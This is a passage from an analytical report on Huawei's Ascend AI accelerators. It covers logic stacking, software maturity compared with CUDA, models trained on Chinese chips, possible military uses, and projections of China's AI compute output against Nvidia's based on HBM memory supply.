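Even the adjusted number counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. That is reasonable for a phone, where space is limited, but less useful for judging what SMIC can produce, since it has to make both dies. Huawei's transistor density falls from 155 million per square millimeter in the old chip to 119 million in the new one when calculated over the total silicon area. The two dies add up to 241 mm², compared with about 140 mm² for the Kirin 9030. Huawei therefore gets roughly a third more transistors from 72% more silicon, though half of the new chip's silicon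 comes from the older and cheaper N+2 process.

The same caution applies to Huawei's goal of matching the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Density on its roadmap rises slowly from 238 million to 292 million in 2030, then jumps to 400 million in 2031. Two full layers of today's process would hold at most 310 million by Huawei's count, so the jump requires a third layer, a denser process or both. Ahmad and Wagner convert the 2031 goal to 295 million by the standard metric. Counted per footprint in the same way, AMD's MI450X accelerator has a theoretical density of 460 million in 2026, with a die from TSMC's N2 process stacked on one from N3P.

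### From a phone chip to an accelerator

Stacking two large dies is far harder than stacking two small ones. Epoch AI illustrates this with its assumed yield of 70% for a 137 mm² phone die, which corresponds to 12% for a die of 800 mm². If a manufacturer bonds whole wafers without choosing the good dies first, both dies in a stack have to work by chance:

- phone dies: 0.70 × 0.70 = 49% of stacks work
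- 800 mm² dies: 0.12 × 0.12 ≈ 1% of stacks work

These numbers don't include bonding failures. If Huawei used smaller dies, stacking two of 400 mm² each (the size of a die in the Ascend 950), about 12% of stacks would work (0.35 × 0.35), the same as for a flat 800 mm² die. Folding a given circuit into two layers therefore needn't reduce its yield much. The loss becomes severe when Huawei stacks dies to fit in more transistors than a flat die could hold, which is what an accelerator needs.

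As with HBM, a manufacturer can avoid much of this by bonding only dies that have passed testing. But it then has to align each die separately, which is slower and makes the finest pad spacing harder to achieve.

Cooling is the other large difference between phone chips and AI chips. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 W, or 0.08 W per square millimeter of the Kirin 9050 Pro's footprint. If only half of a 600 W Ascend card's power went into its 800 mm² of logic, the logic would draw 0.38 W per square millimeter, and a second layer with the same power would double that figure. A stack also has to deliver current through vias in the lower die, which take up space that transistors could use.

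If Huawei solves these problems, an accelerator could gain more from stacking than a phone does. A flat chip's memory and network connections sit along its edges. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the edge available for these connections. Adding a second layer of logic makes this mismatch worse. Placing memory above or below the logic would remove the mismatch, because connections could then cover the whole face of the die. Huawei would still need DRAM that it can bond this way.

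China can still buy most of the machines it needs to stack chips. EV Group of Austria leads in tools that bond whole wafers, and Besi of the Netherlands leads in tools that bond single dies. US export controls don't explicitly cover either kind, according to Epoch AI. China accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. In early 2026, Besi's unit orders for hybrid bonders more than doubled from a year earlier. This suggests growing Chinese demand, though not necessarily from Huawei's suppliers. China also has experienced packaging companies, but YMTC's experience with bonding wafers comes from flash memory, which runs cooler than logic and tolerates more defects.

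The controls cover some of the equipment for making vias. Epoch AI expects these restrictions to matter most when Huawei moves to three or more layers, but even the two-layer Kirin 9050 Pro depends on 80,000 vias.

Huawei plans to gain experience with LogicFolding, its method of stacking logic, on three more generations of phone chips before using it in an Ascend AI chip. TrendForce reports that a revised version of Huawei's paper on tau scaling names the Ascend line as the next to use the method. Epoch AI lists the Ascend 990, due in 2030, as the first Ascend to do so. Nvidia will probably stack logic sooner. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman generation in 2028, with two layers on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process and over 500 million transistors per square millimeter of footprint. The Ascend 970, due the same year, would have about 137 million in a single layer.

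## What can Chinese developers and the military do with these chips?

A chip reaches its peak arithmetic rate only if its circuits never wait for data or instructions. How close developers get to that rate depends largely on software, and Huawei's software is younger than Nvidia's.

### How software changes the speed of a chip

The standard measure for training is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as:

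MFU = tokens processed per second × operations per token ÷ peak operations per second

Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter the model uses, two to compute an answer and four to work out how to correct the parameters. A model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token therefore needs about 300 billion operations per token. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a study of training on Huawei's SuperPoDs, uses a peak of about 353 trillion operations per second for one chip. At that rate, the chip would process about 1,177 tokens per second. At 12% of the peak (an MFU of 12%), it would process about 140, and at 34% about 400.

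Those two percentages are close to real results. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes raising MFU from 11.67% to 34.22% while training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910Cs. Better software on the same chips sped up training nearly as much as tripling the number of chips would have.

The team first measured where the time went and found that communication between chips took 52% of it. In the remaining computing time, ordinary matrix multiplication kept the matrix circuits more than 90% busy. But about a quarter of the computing time went to sparse attention, in which the model uses only selected parts of the earlier text. During sparse attention, the arithmetic circuits worked less than 10% of the time, and the chip spent the rest fetching scattered data and calculating its addresses. The team then divided the model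 differently among the chips, overlapped more communication with computation, and used an AI agent to tune the slowest kernels, the small programs that run on the accelerator.

An MFU of 34% is respectable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends aiming for more than 40%, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports only 21% for the main training of a model on Nvidia B300s. But the B300 has a much higher peak, 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and faster chips are harder to keep busy. The peak of 353 trillion in *HyperParallel-FSDP* appears to be for one of the 910C's two dies. If so, a whole 910C at 34% does about 240 trillion useful operations per second, compared with about 470 trillion for a B300 at 21%.

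The comparison is rough because the models differ and teams count operations differently. For example, the Beam team leaves out the core attention arithmetic, while *HyperParallel-FSDP* includes it. The workload matters even more, so a single utilization figure for "Ascend" would mean very little. On the older Ascend 910B, *TurboGR* (2026) found an MFU of 0.43% for a tiny recommendation model and 39% for one about 1,200 times as large.

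### CANN and CUDA

A CUDA programmer writes instructions for one thread, and the chip runs thousands of threads at once, each of which can read a different memory address. Engineers call this SIMT ("single instruction, multiple threads"). Huawei's earlier Ascend chips rely on SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data"), which applies each instruction to a whole block of numbers that the programmer has already put in order.

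That leaves more work for the programmer. Someone writing in Ascend C, the programming language of Huawei's CANN, has to split the data into tiles that fit a small on-chip buffer, queue the transfers so that they overlap with the arithmetic, and specify when each stage must wait for another (*AgenticCANN*, 2026). Both people and AI coding tools also have very little public Ascend C code to learn from. *CANN Bench* (2026), a set of programming tests for such tools, needed its own tasks because CUDA exercises don't carry over directly.

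Most developers never write kernels. They work in PyTorch, a framework that calls finished kernels, and notice them only when one is missing or slow. For example, *How well does graph superoptimization transfer* (2026) describes moving Mirage, a tool that searches for faster ways to arrange a model's calculations, to Ascend. The researchers used Triton, a language meant to work on several kinds of chip, but they could not install Mirage without Nvidia's software until they had separated the two. They also had to add support for operations as basic as softmax, which nearly every language model uses.

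Huawei is trying to get outsiders to fill such gaps. In August 2025 its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, announced that it would open-source CANN and its Mind series of AI development tools, according to Tencent's technology news desk. This would let developers diagnose faults and contribute fixes themselves. Epoch AI sees the beginnings of a feedback loop like Nvidia's, in which leading AI labs use the chips for demanding work and expose weaknesses that can be fixed in the next version. But it considers CANN years behind CUDA and notes that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

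The Ascend 950 also changes the hardware. In September 2025 Xu said its vector units support both SIMD and SIMT, and it can read memory in pieces of 128 bytes, down from 512. Both changes should help with scattered reads like those that slowed sparse attention on the 910C. If a kernel needs 128 bytes from each of many places, the 910C fetches four times as much data as it uses. SIMT support makes CUDA kernels easier to rewrite for Ascend, but it doesn't let the chip run CUDA programs unchanged, and a kernel tuned for Nvidia's memory layout would need retuning.

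### Which models have Chinese chips trained?

In pre-training, a language model learns from trillions of tokens of text, usually on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Post-training then adapts the model with far less data. In inference, the finished model answers users. Announcements often do not clearly distinguish these three stages.

| Model | Date | What domestic chips reportedly did | Basis |
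|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R2 | 2025 | Failed at training, used for inference | Anonymous sources |
| GLM-Image | Early 2026 | All training | Developer's statement |
| GLM-5 | Early 2026 | Inference, with full training disputed | Conflicting accounts |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | Part of training, stage unknown | Huawei's statement |
| LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | Pre-training, post-training and inference | Developer's statement |
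| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adapted in Shenzhen | July 2026 | Post-training | Technical report |

After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, officials encouraged it to move from Nvidia to Huawei. DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run for R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, according to a Financial Times report recounted in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascends for inference. SiliconANGLE (2025) mentions complaints about stability, slow links between chips and inferior software.

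Huawei's chips may not have been the only reason for the delay. Two months earlier, TechNode (2025) relayed a report that DeepSeek's chief executive was dissatisfied with R2's performance and that Nvidia's H20 was in short supply.

It is less clear which chips DeepSeek used to train its next major model, V4. Huawei said that DeepSeek had used its chips for part of the training of the smaller version, V4-Flash, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. DeepSeek didn't say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. An unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips, though Reuters could not learn how the official knew. Both claims could be true if DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for pre-training and Huawei's Ascend chips for some of the later training.

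The Shenzhen project is better documented but proves less than its scale suggests. The team started with DeepSeek's finished V4-Pro and specialized it in operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and allocating resources, which raised its average score on four tests from 70.2% to 77.3%. Because the team updated every parameter, the chips had to hold and synchronize the whole 1.6-trillion-parameter model. That is a serious engineering test, but the chips didn't have to keep the model stable through trillions of tokens of training.

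Claims about Z.ai, another Chinese developer, need similar care. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* reports that the company trained its image model GLM-Image entirely on Ascend servers. A blog post about the company's much larger language model, *GLM-5*, makes the same claim about that model and credits Reuters. But the company statement Reuters quoted mentioned domestic chips only "for inference".

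The strongest evidence of pre-training on Chinese chips comes from the delivery company Meituan. On June 30, 2026, it released LongCat-2.0, which also has 1.6 trillion parameters. Meituan's *LongCat 2.0 bucket* states that the whole training run used "AI ASIC superpods" and covered more than 35 trillion tokens without returning to an earlier saved version. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that the cluster had over 50,000 Chinese chips. The model was competitive, beating GPT-5.5 but not Claude Opus 4.8 on one demanding programming test.

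Meituan says the pre-training took "millions of accelerator-hours". A cluster of 50,000 chips provides 1.2 million accelerator-hours a day, so even 10 million would take little more than a week if the run used every chip. If Meituan's figure is literal, the run tested the cluster's reliability for less time than some frontier training runs, which take months.

Meituan hasn't named the chip it used to train LongCat-2.0. According to xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, observers inferred that it was the Ascend 910C from details such as 64 GB of memory per die. If they are right, many of the "domestic" chips probably contained TSMC logic and Korean memory. LongCat-2.0 would then show that Chinese chip designs and software can support pre-training at this scale, but not that Chinese factories can supply the chips.

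Huawei's newer training hardware has little track record so far. In an October 2026 exchange published by the news outlet Jiemian, Xu said that SuperPoDs with the 950DT were still being tested and that volume deliveries were due around the end of the year. He expected developers to train many models on them from 2027. His colleague Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip subsidiary, said software had been a huge obstacle only two years earlier because academics had learned to work with CUDA.

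### Running models at scale

Inference is easier than training because the parameters don't change and a fault usually affects only the requests in progress. The hardware gap is also smaller in some cases. In DeepSeek's earlier tests, the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's inference performance, according to Tom's Hardware. domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China's AI race* cites a Reuters report that the 950PR clearly outperforms Nvidia's H20, but not the H200.

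Getting a new model running can still take a lot of work. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes setting up two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend 910 devices. One graded the answers of other models, and the other answered questions about images. Yu had to make twelve changes to vLLM-Ascend, the Huawei version of a popular program for serving models, before both ran correctly.

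Some of the defects caused crashes. A worse one passed data incorrectly between two groups of chips and corrupted the answers without any error message. Yu turned off several features meant to increase speed because they gave wrong results or failed. Under sustained load, the chips sometimes reported faults that stopped the program, and an automatic monitor had to restart it.

With those repairs the image model matched or exceeded its reference scores, so the chips could do the work correctly. Yu tested only one server and one software version, and didn't run the same jobs on Nvidia hardware. V4-Flash also has unusual components that fewer people had tested on Ascend. A large developer can spread the cost of such repairs over thousands of servers, while a small company with one server pays all of it.

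DeepSeek does some of this work itself. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a kernel that sends data between chips while they compute, which makes inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast in general use. DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips but published only the CUDA version. DeepSeek calculates that a chip can hide this communication completely if it performs no more than 6,144 operations for each byte its network can carry. According to its specifications, the 950DT performs about 1,000 operations per byte (1,000 trillion operations and 1 TB per second), so its links are fast enough if the software is good and the network isn't congested.

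Many buyers now want these chips but don't know when they can get them. Within a week of DeepSeek V4's release in April 2026, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had approached Huawei about Ascend 950 orders, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026). CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026) reports that a shortage of high-end chips limited how much DeepSeek could serve V4-Pro, and that the company expected to cut the model's price substantially once Ascend 950 systems arrived in volume.

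Bloomberg originally reported DeepSeek's acquisition of 160,000 Ascend 950DTs as a plan, though some accounts from September 2026 treat it as a completed purchase. According to TechNode's (2026) summary of the report, DeepSeek would use the chips for inference, not training, at its Inner Mongolia data center, and the schedule depends on Huawei's output. CBINEWS adds that delivery could take more than a year.

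If each chip needed 1.2 kW including networking and cooling, 160,000 would draw about 190 MW, only part of the gigawatt or so that DeepSeek wants the site to reach. They would also take half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Xu said in October that a cluster of 256,000 Ascend 950s was being deployed and tested. If that cluster also uses 950DTs, the two projects need 416,000, so at least one would have to wait for chips made in 2027.

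### A larger share is not a larger supply

The market research firm IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, according to Tencent's report.

| Supplier | Cards shipped in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% |
| All Chinese firms | 1.65 million | 41% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% |
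| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% |

Huawei's number is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that it produced 800,000 Ascends that year. But IDC's shares are based on the number of cards, which vary widely in performance. Nvidia's H20 has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic rate, so 2.2 million H20s would equal 330,000 H100s. The 910C has roughly three-quarters of the H100's rate. The figures don't break down either company's sales by model, but if Nvidia sold mainly H20s and Huawei mainly 910Cs, Huawei delivered more total arithmetic capacity with far fewer cards. Nvidia would still have delivered more total memory bandwidth, at 4 TB/s per H20 against 3.2 TB/s per 910C.

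In October 2026 Xu went further and said that Ascend "should" already have passed Nvidia in China. He based this on the data Huawei can count and admitted that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. His claim doesn't contradict IDC's figures, which cover the previous year, but Huawei sells Ascend chips and he gave no numbers.

Huawei could pass Nvidia in market share without making more chips. If sales restrictions cut Nvidia's shipments from 2.2 million to 500,000 and everyone else's stayed the same, Huawei's share would rise from 20% to 35%, while Chinese buyers would receive 1.7 million fewer cards. Huawei's output does seem to be growing, since Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million. But half of those should be 950PRs, and Xu said in October that the volume of 950PRs on the market was "not large", which makes the estimate look somewhat optimistic.

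Xu said Huawei can't meet Chinese demand and so exports very few Ascends. He expected supply and demand for AI hardware to balance worldwide around 2029, and somewhat later in China.

### Military and security use

Many military uses need few chips. A drone that recognizes vehicles runs a small model on a low-power chip, which a foundry can make on an older process. Summarizing reports, translating intercepted messages or answering staff officers' questions takes a larger model, but Yu's server with 16 Ascend devices ran a compressed version of V4-Flash and could handle batches of 128 requests. DeepSeek's models are free to download, so an army can copy one to a closed network and run it without a foreign supplier or an internet connection.

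A thousand such servers would use 16,000 devices, or about 2% of the accelerators Huawei shipped in 2025. If the government gives the armed forces priority, a shortage that holds back DeepSeek need not limit this military use. Adapting an open model to military documents takes more hardware, but only temporarily. Only a few tasks require clusters of tens of thousands of chips, mainly pre-training a secret model from scratch and perhaps analyzing satellite images or running battle simulations on a very large scale.

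There is much less evidence of what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys. The best-known study of its purchases, *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022), examined public contracts from 2020 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Nearly all of the 97 AI chips it could identify were American designs, and it found no orders for high-end Chinese ones. The contracts predate both the 2022 export controls and the later Ascend chips.

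Reuters reported in October 2025 that tenders and patents from the PLA and related institutions still mentioned Nvidia chips, including restricted models. But an analyst who had reviewed several hundred tenders told Reuters that more contractors were claiming to use only domestic hardware, such as Huawei's.

Tenders and contractors' claims show what military units want and what suppliers promise, but they don't confirm deliveries. The most sensitive contracts are also the least likely to be public. These records can't establish how many Ascends the PLA has, whether it operates a large cluster, or how well its systems work. Reliability could matter more to the PLA than to a commercial user, because an automatic restart is tolerable when a server is summarizing documents overnight but not when it is helping to identify incoming missiles.

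## How much AI compute does the domestic track produce, and can it keep growing?

The most detailed public estimate of Huawei's output comes from Epoch AI, whose median for 2026 is 1.5 million accelerators, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Its analysts worked out how much memory of each kind Huawei could get and which chips that memory fits, so the estimate can be recalculated without foreign memory.

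### Rebuilding the 2026 estimate

The table counts both versions of the Ascend 950 as 0.505 of an H100 and the older 910C as 0.77. The 910C ratio is implied by *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | LPDDR-type, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
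| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM obtained earlier | 430,000 | 331,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 871,000 |

The total is 1% below Epoch AI's figure of 880,000, probably because the two calculations rate the 910C slightly differently. Nvidia's estimated output for the year is 23 million H100-equivalents. The chips with Chinese HBM equal 0.5% of that. Adding the 950PR brings the domestic total to 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output. The remaining 371,000, more than two-fifths of Huawei's output, come from chips that use foreign HBM.

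Even the 500,000 may depend on foreign parts outside the accelerator. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that TSMC was making both the network switches for Huawei's large systems and its data-center processors, through shell companies. They also thought Huawei was stockpiling the switches.

The largest entry in the table is one of the least certain. The figure of 750,000 chips is a reported production target, and Tom's Hardware noted that full-scale shipments would begin only in the second half of the year. If Huawei finished only two-thirds of these chips by December, its total would fall to about 745,000 H100-equivalents. A late start for the 950DT could reduce it further. Epoch AI notes that its estimated total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own shipment plans, but this is weak confirmation if both are based on the same targets.

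### The foreign stock behind past output

Huawei's earlier growth relied heavily on logic dies that TSMC had made for an intermediary, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs with one die each. For 2025 they expected 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs with two dies each. If all the 2024 chips were 910Bs, the two years required:

507,000 + 152,000 + 2 × 653,000 ≈ 1.97 million dies

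If a fifth of the packages were lost in assembly, the number of dies needed rises to about 2.5 million. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, so it could have built all of these chips without SMIC. McGuire raises the same possibility in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. He finds it suspicious that the Ascend 950 has a lower performance rating than the 910C, though smaller dies, chosen for better yield, would also explain this. Patel and colleagues, however, thought SMIC was making large numbers of Ascend dies in 2025, many of which would have to wait for memory.

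They expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026. Running out of foreign HBM is more serious because memory is scarcer than logic.

Chinese companies acquired about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 export controls took full effect. Patel and colleagues attribute 11.4 million of them to Samsung, which had struggled to sell its HBM to Western accelerator makers. Samsung shipped 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline.

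Epoch AI calculates what remained from the number of chips Huawei had already built. The stacks held 16 GB each, so a 910B needed four and a 910C eight. Assuming that Huawei received 80% of the stockpile and that 80% of packages worked:

- Huawei's share: 13 million × 80% = 10.4 million stacks
- used by the end of 2025: (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.80 = 7.6 million stacks
- left for 2026: 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 910Cs

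Memory smuggled in 2025 accounts for the other 150,000 910Cs in the estimate, because it let Huawei save enough of its stockpile to make them. The amount left in the stockpile is sensitive to the assumptions. If Huawei had received 90% of the stacks, it would have had enough left for 410,000 910Cs instead of 280,000. Huawei can't use these stacks in the 950DT, which needs faster memory and 24 GB per stack, so the 910C, a chip from 2025, still makes up over a quarter of the units in 2026.

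Smuggled HBM is the most speculative part. Epoch AI looked at two distributors of Samsung products that allegedly sell restricted memory to China. It treated their revenue above a baseline as HBM sales, converted it at $15 per gigabyte and assigned 80% of the memory to Huawei. With the same packaging losses as before, the 80,000 950DTs built with smuggled HBM in 2026 correspond to about $180 million of sales. But Reuters' sources said Chinese buyers were paying several times the price abroad. At $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would cover only about 27,000 chips. Patel and colleagues thought this channel had closed by September 2025, though they expected others might exist.

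| Foreign supply | Estimated size | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC logic dies | 2.9 million | Around June 2026, according to Patel and colleagues |
| HBM stockpile | 13 million stacks | End of 2025 (Patel and colleagues) or during 2026 (Epoch AI) |
| Smuggled HBM | Enough for 80,000 950DTs in 2026 | No fixed date, depends on enforcement |

### Growth to 2028 and 2030

With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to rise from about 121,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to just under 1 million in 2028. The yearly growth factor is the square root of the two-year increase:

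(1,000,000 ÷ 121,000)^½ ≈ 2.9

About 980,000 Ascend 960s would provide that much compute. The number of chips would therefore double each year, and each chip would be twice as powerful by the end.

For 2030, Epoch AI gives a much rougher estimate of 12 to 18 million. It assumes that by the end of that year Chinese manufacturers will start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Some analysts expect only 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month.

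| Output | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Chinese HBM only | 2026–2028 | 2.9-fold |
| Huawei, optimistic case | 2028–2030 | 3.5- to 4.2-fold |
| Nvidia | 2026–2028 | 2.1-fold |
| AI chips sold worldwide | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold |

The worldwide rate comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which tracks the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. The rate was roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips enter the data.

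If these projections hold, the part of Huawei's output that uses Chinese HBM will grow faster than the world's supply of AI compute, but it starts from such a small base that it will still be comparatively small after several years. Epoch AI estimates that the optimistic 2030 figure is 12% to 18% of Nvidia's output in 2028. Nvidia's output will probably grow in the following two years, however. If it keeps growing 2.1-fold a year, it will reach about 435 million H100-equivalents in 2030, and the Huawei figure will be 3% to 4% of that.

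The 2030 figure also depends on a chip whose specifications nobody outside Huawei knows. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will make only the Ascend 980 that year, with 384 GB of memory and four times the arithmetic rate of the 960. Each gigabyte of HBM would then support three times as much compute as in the 960. The rest of the growth, between four- and sixfold, comes from a larger HBM supply. If Huawei increased the memory per chip fourfold as well, the 980 would need 1,152 GB, and the same HBM supply would support only 4 to 6 million H100-equivalents.

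A chip with more compute per gigabyte also needs more logic silicon. At the Ascend 950's performance per square millimeter, 12 million H100-equivalents would take the silicon of about 24 million 950s. A 20% denser process reduces this to 20 million. If one wafer still supplies 20 finished 950s, Huawei will need:

20 million ÷ 20 ÷ 12 ≈ 83,000 wafers a month

It would need about 124,000 for 18 million H100-equivalents. Both figures exceed the 80,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast for all of SMIC's advanced production in 2027. Better yields and circuits could lower the requirement, but on this path SMIC would become a bottleneck again just as memory became easier to get.

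### Why total output can stall

Including foreign memory in the total makes the growth of the domestic part harder to see. The next table is an illustration, not a forecast from any of the sources. It assumes that Chinese HBM follows Epoch AI's path to 2028 at a constant growth rate, and that the 950PR and smuggling stay at their 2026 levels.

| Thousand H100-equivalents | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
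| Chips with Chinese HBM | 120 | 350 | 990 |
| 950PR | 380 | 380 | 380 |
| 910C with earlier foreign HBM | 330 | 0 | 0 |
| Chips with smuggled HBM | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 870 | 770 | 1,410 |

Output of chips that use Chinese HBM nearly triples in 2027, but total output falls by 11% because Huawei loses more from the end of the 910C than it gains from CXMT's HBM. Total output in 2028 is 62% higher than in 2026, which is growth of about 27% a year. Worldwide sales of AI compute would grow more than sixfold over the same two years if the current rate continued. Huawei's output would fall from nearly 4% of Nvidia's to about 1.4%.

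Huawei can fairly easily avoid a fall in 2027 by making 28% more 950PRs, provided it can get the memory. But its total shipments could easily be a misleading measure of the domestic industry in these years, because growth up to 2026 overstated Chinese factories' ability to supply AI chips and a flat 2027 could understate their progress.

### Memory supply and compute per gigabyte

The gap with Nvidia has two parts. One is how much more usable HBM Nvidia gets, after allowing for wafers and yields at the memory makers and losses in packaging. The other is how much compute each company pairs with a gigabyte of that memory. For Huawei's output with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI puts them at:

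- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 197
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 99

Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028. Chinese memory makers would shrink the gap in usable HBM by a factor of more than six, but Nvidia's better chips would offset about half of that gain. If Huawei had as much usable HBM as Nvidia in 2028, it would still produce only a ninth as much compute.

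Even large-scale smuggling of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI considers an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. Huawei's output would then reach about 11 million H100-equivalents, only 11% of Nvidia's. At $15 per gigabyte, the smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion, an implausibly large sum for illegal trade.

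The factor of nine is uncertain because it depends on Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, whose memory specification was not settled. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB per chip, while earlier reports mentioned 1 TB and later ones as little as 192 GB. At 1 TB per chip, a fixed supply of HBM would support a quarter as much Nvidia compute, and Nvidia would lead by about 25 times instead of 100. The later reports make the larger gap more likely.

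Measuring memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic also narrows it. Huawei's 950DT carries slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's 2026 chips, so the factor of 2.7 becomes 0.96 and the total gap is 71 times. In 2028 the gap is 32 times. For Huawei's whole output in 2026, including the chips with foreign memory, the calculation is:

(750,000 × 1.6 + 430,000 × 3.2 + 320,000 × 4) ÷ 3.35 ≈ 1.15 million

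The figures in brackets are each chip's memory bandwidth in terabytes per second; the H100's is 3.35. The combined bandwidth is 5.6% of Nvidia's total, compared with 3.8% for arithmetic.

Bandwidth isn't a full measure of usefulness either. Epoch AI found that over a recent year, worldwide capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The newest systems can improve by more than their arithmetic suggests. If Nvidia's customers have more of those systems, changing the measure may also make the gap look wider.

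### Testing the projections

Reaching 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 depends on better HBM yields. By the same wafer calculation as for 2026, CXMT would start about 726,000 HBM wafers for chips finished in 2028, compared with 106,000 for 2026. Huawei's share of these wafers falls, so its supply rises only about sixfold. But 980,000 chips with 288 GB each need twelve times as much memory as the 240,000 chips of 2026. Each wafer must therefore provide about twice as much usable memory, through higher yield or denser dies. Without any improvement, Huawei would produce around 500,000 H100-equivalents.

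CXMT could plausibly double its yield, given its low starting point. If it nearly tripled its yield instead, matching SK Hynix, Huawei would reach roughly 1.4 million, still less than 2% of Nvidia's projected output.

Huawei's decision to launch the 960DT early in 2027 could lower that year's compute output, because a fixed supply of HBM provides a third less compute in 960DTs than in 950DTs. Epoch AI's projections still have the 960 arriving at the end of the year. In the illustration above, putting the same memory in 960DTs instead of 950DTs would reduce 2027 output from 350,000 H100-equivalents to about 230,000. Total bandwidth would fall by only a fifth, and customers would have fewer chips to connect, so Huawei may still prefer the newer chip.

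Making more chips without HBM, such as the 950PR, would change the result most. Epoch AI's baseline of 1% of Nvidia's output excludes the 950PR, which seems too strict. The chip has roughly half the H100's computing speed and half its memory bandwidth, so its ratio of operations to bytes read from memory is similar (625, compared with about 590 for the H100), although a single 950PR still generates text slowly. Quadrupling production to 3 million a year would add about 1.1 million H100-equivalents to the 2026 level. Making all 3 million would take around 12,500 SMIC wafers a month, if one wafer supplies 20 chips.

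Epoch AI considers wider use of LPDDR-type memory an option but found no sign of it in Huawei's memory specifications through 2029. Huawei's later decision to make a 960PR suggests that it may keep using this type of memory, though LPDDR is also in short supply.

Other Chinese designers add to Huawei's total, but their chips are less powerful on average. ChinaTalk estimates that Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and six smaller companies have sold about 1.2 million AI chips, compared with Huawei's 1.25 million. Their chips have the combined computing power of 204,000 H100s, and Huawei's have that of 701,000. If the proportions were the same in 2026, including the other designers would raise the total from Huawei's 880,000 H100 equivalents to about 1.14 million, or 5% of Nvidia's output. All of these designers, including Huawei, compete for the same Chinese HBM, so more memory for one leaves less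 for the others. The total also isn't fully domestic, because it counts chips designed by Chinese companies regardless of where they were made.

Domestically designed chips provide only about a third of the compute Chinese companies can use. ChinaTalk estimates the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), including about 450,000 from legal imports, another 450,000 from smuggled chips, and about a million from access to foreign data centers. The smuggling figure is especially uncertain. Epoch AI's tally of public allegations through 2025 came to almost 300,000, and many of those cases are unproven.

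### Why other estimates differ

Forecasts of Huawei's output vary partly because some count dies and others count finished chips. SemiWiki reported a plan to supply up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, enough for at most 800,000 chips with two dies each, or about half of Epoch AI's estimate. The IEEE Communications Society added that the 1.6 million includes dies already in Huawei's inventory.

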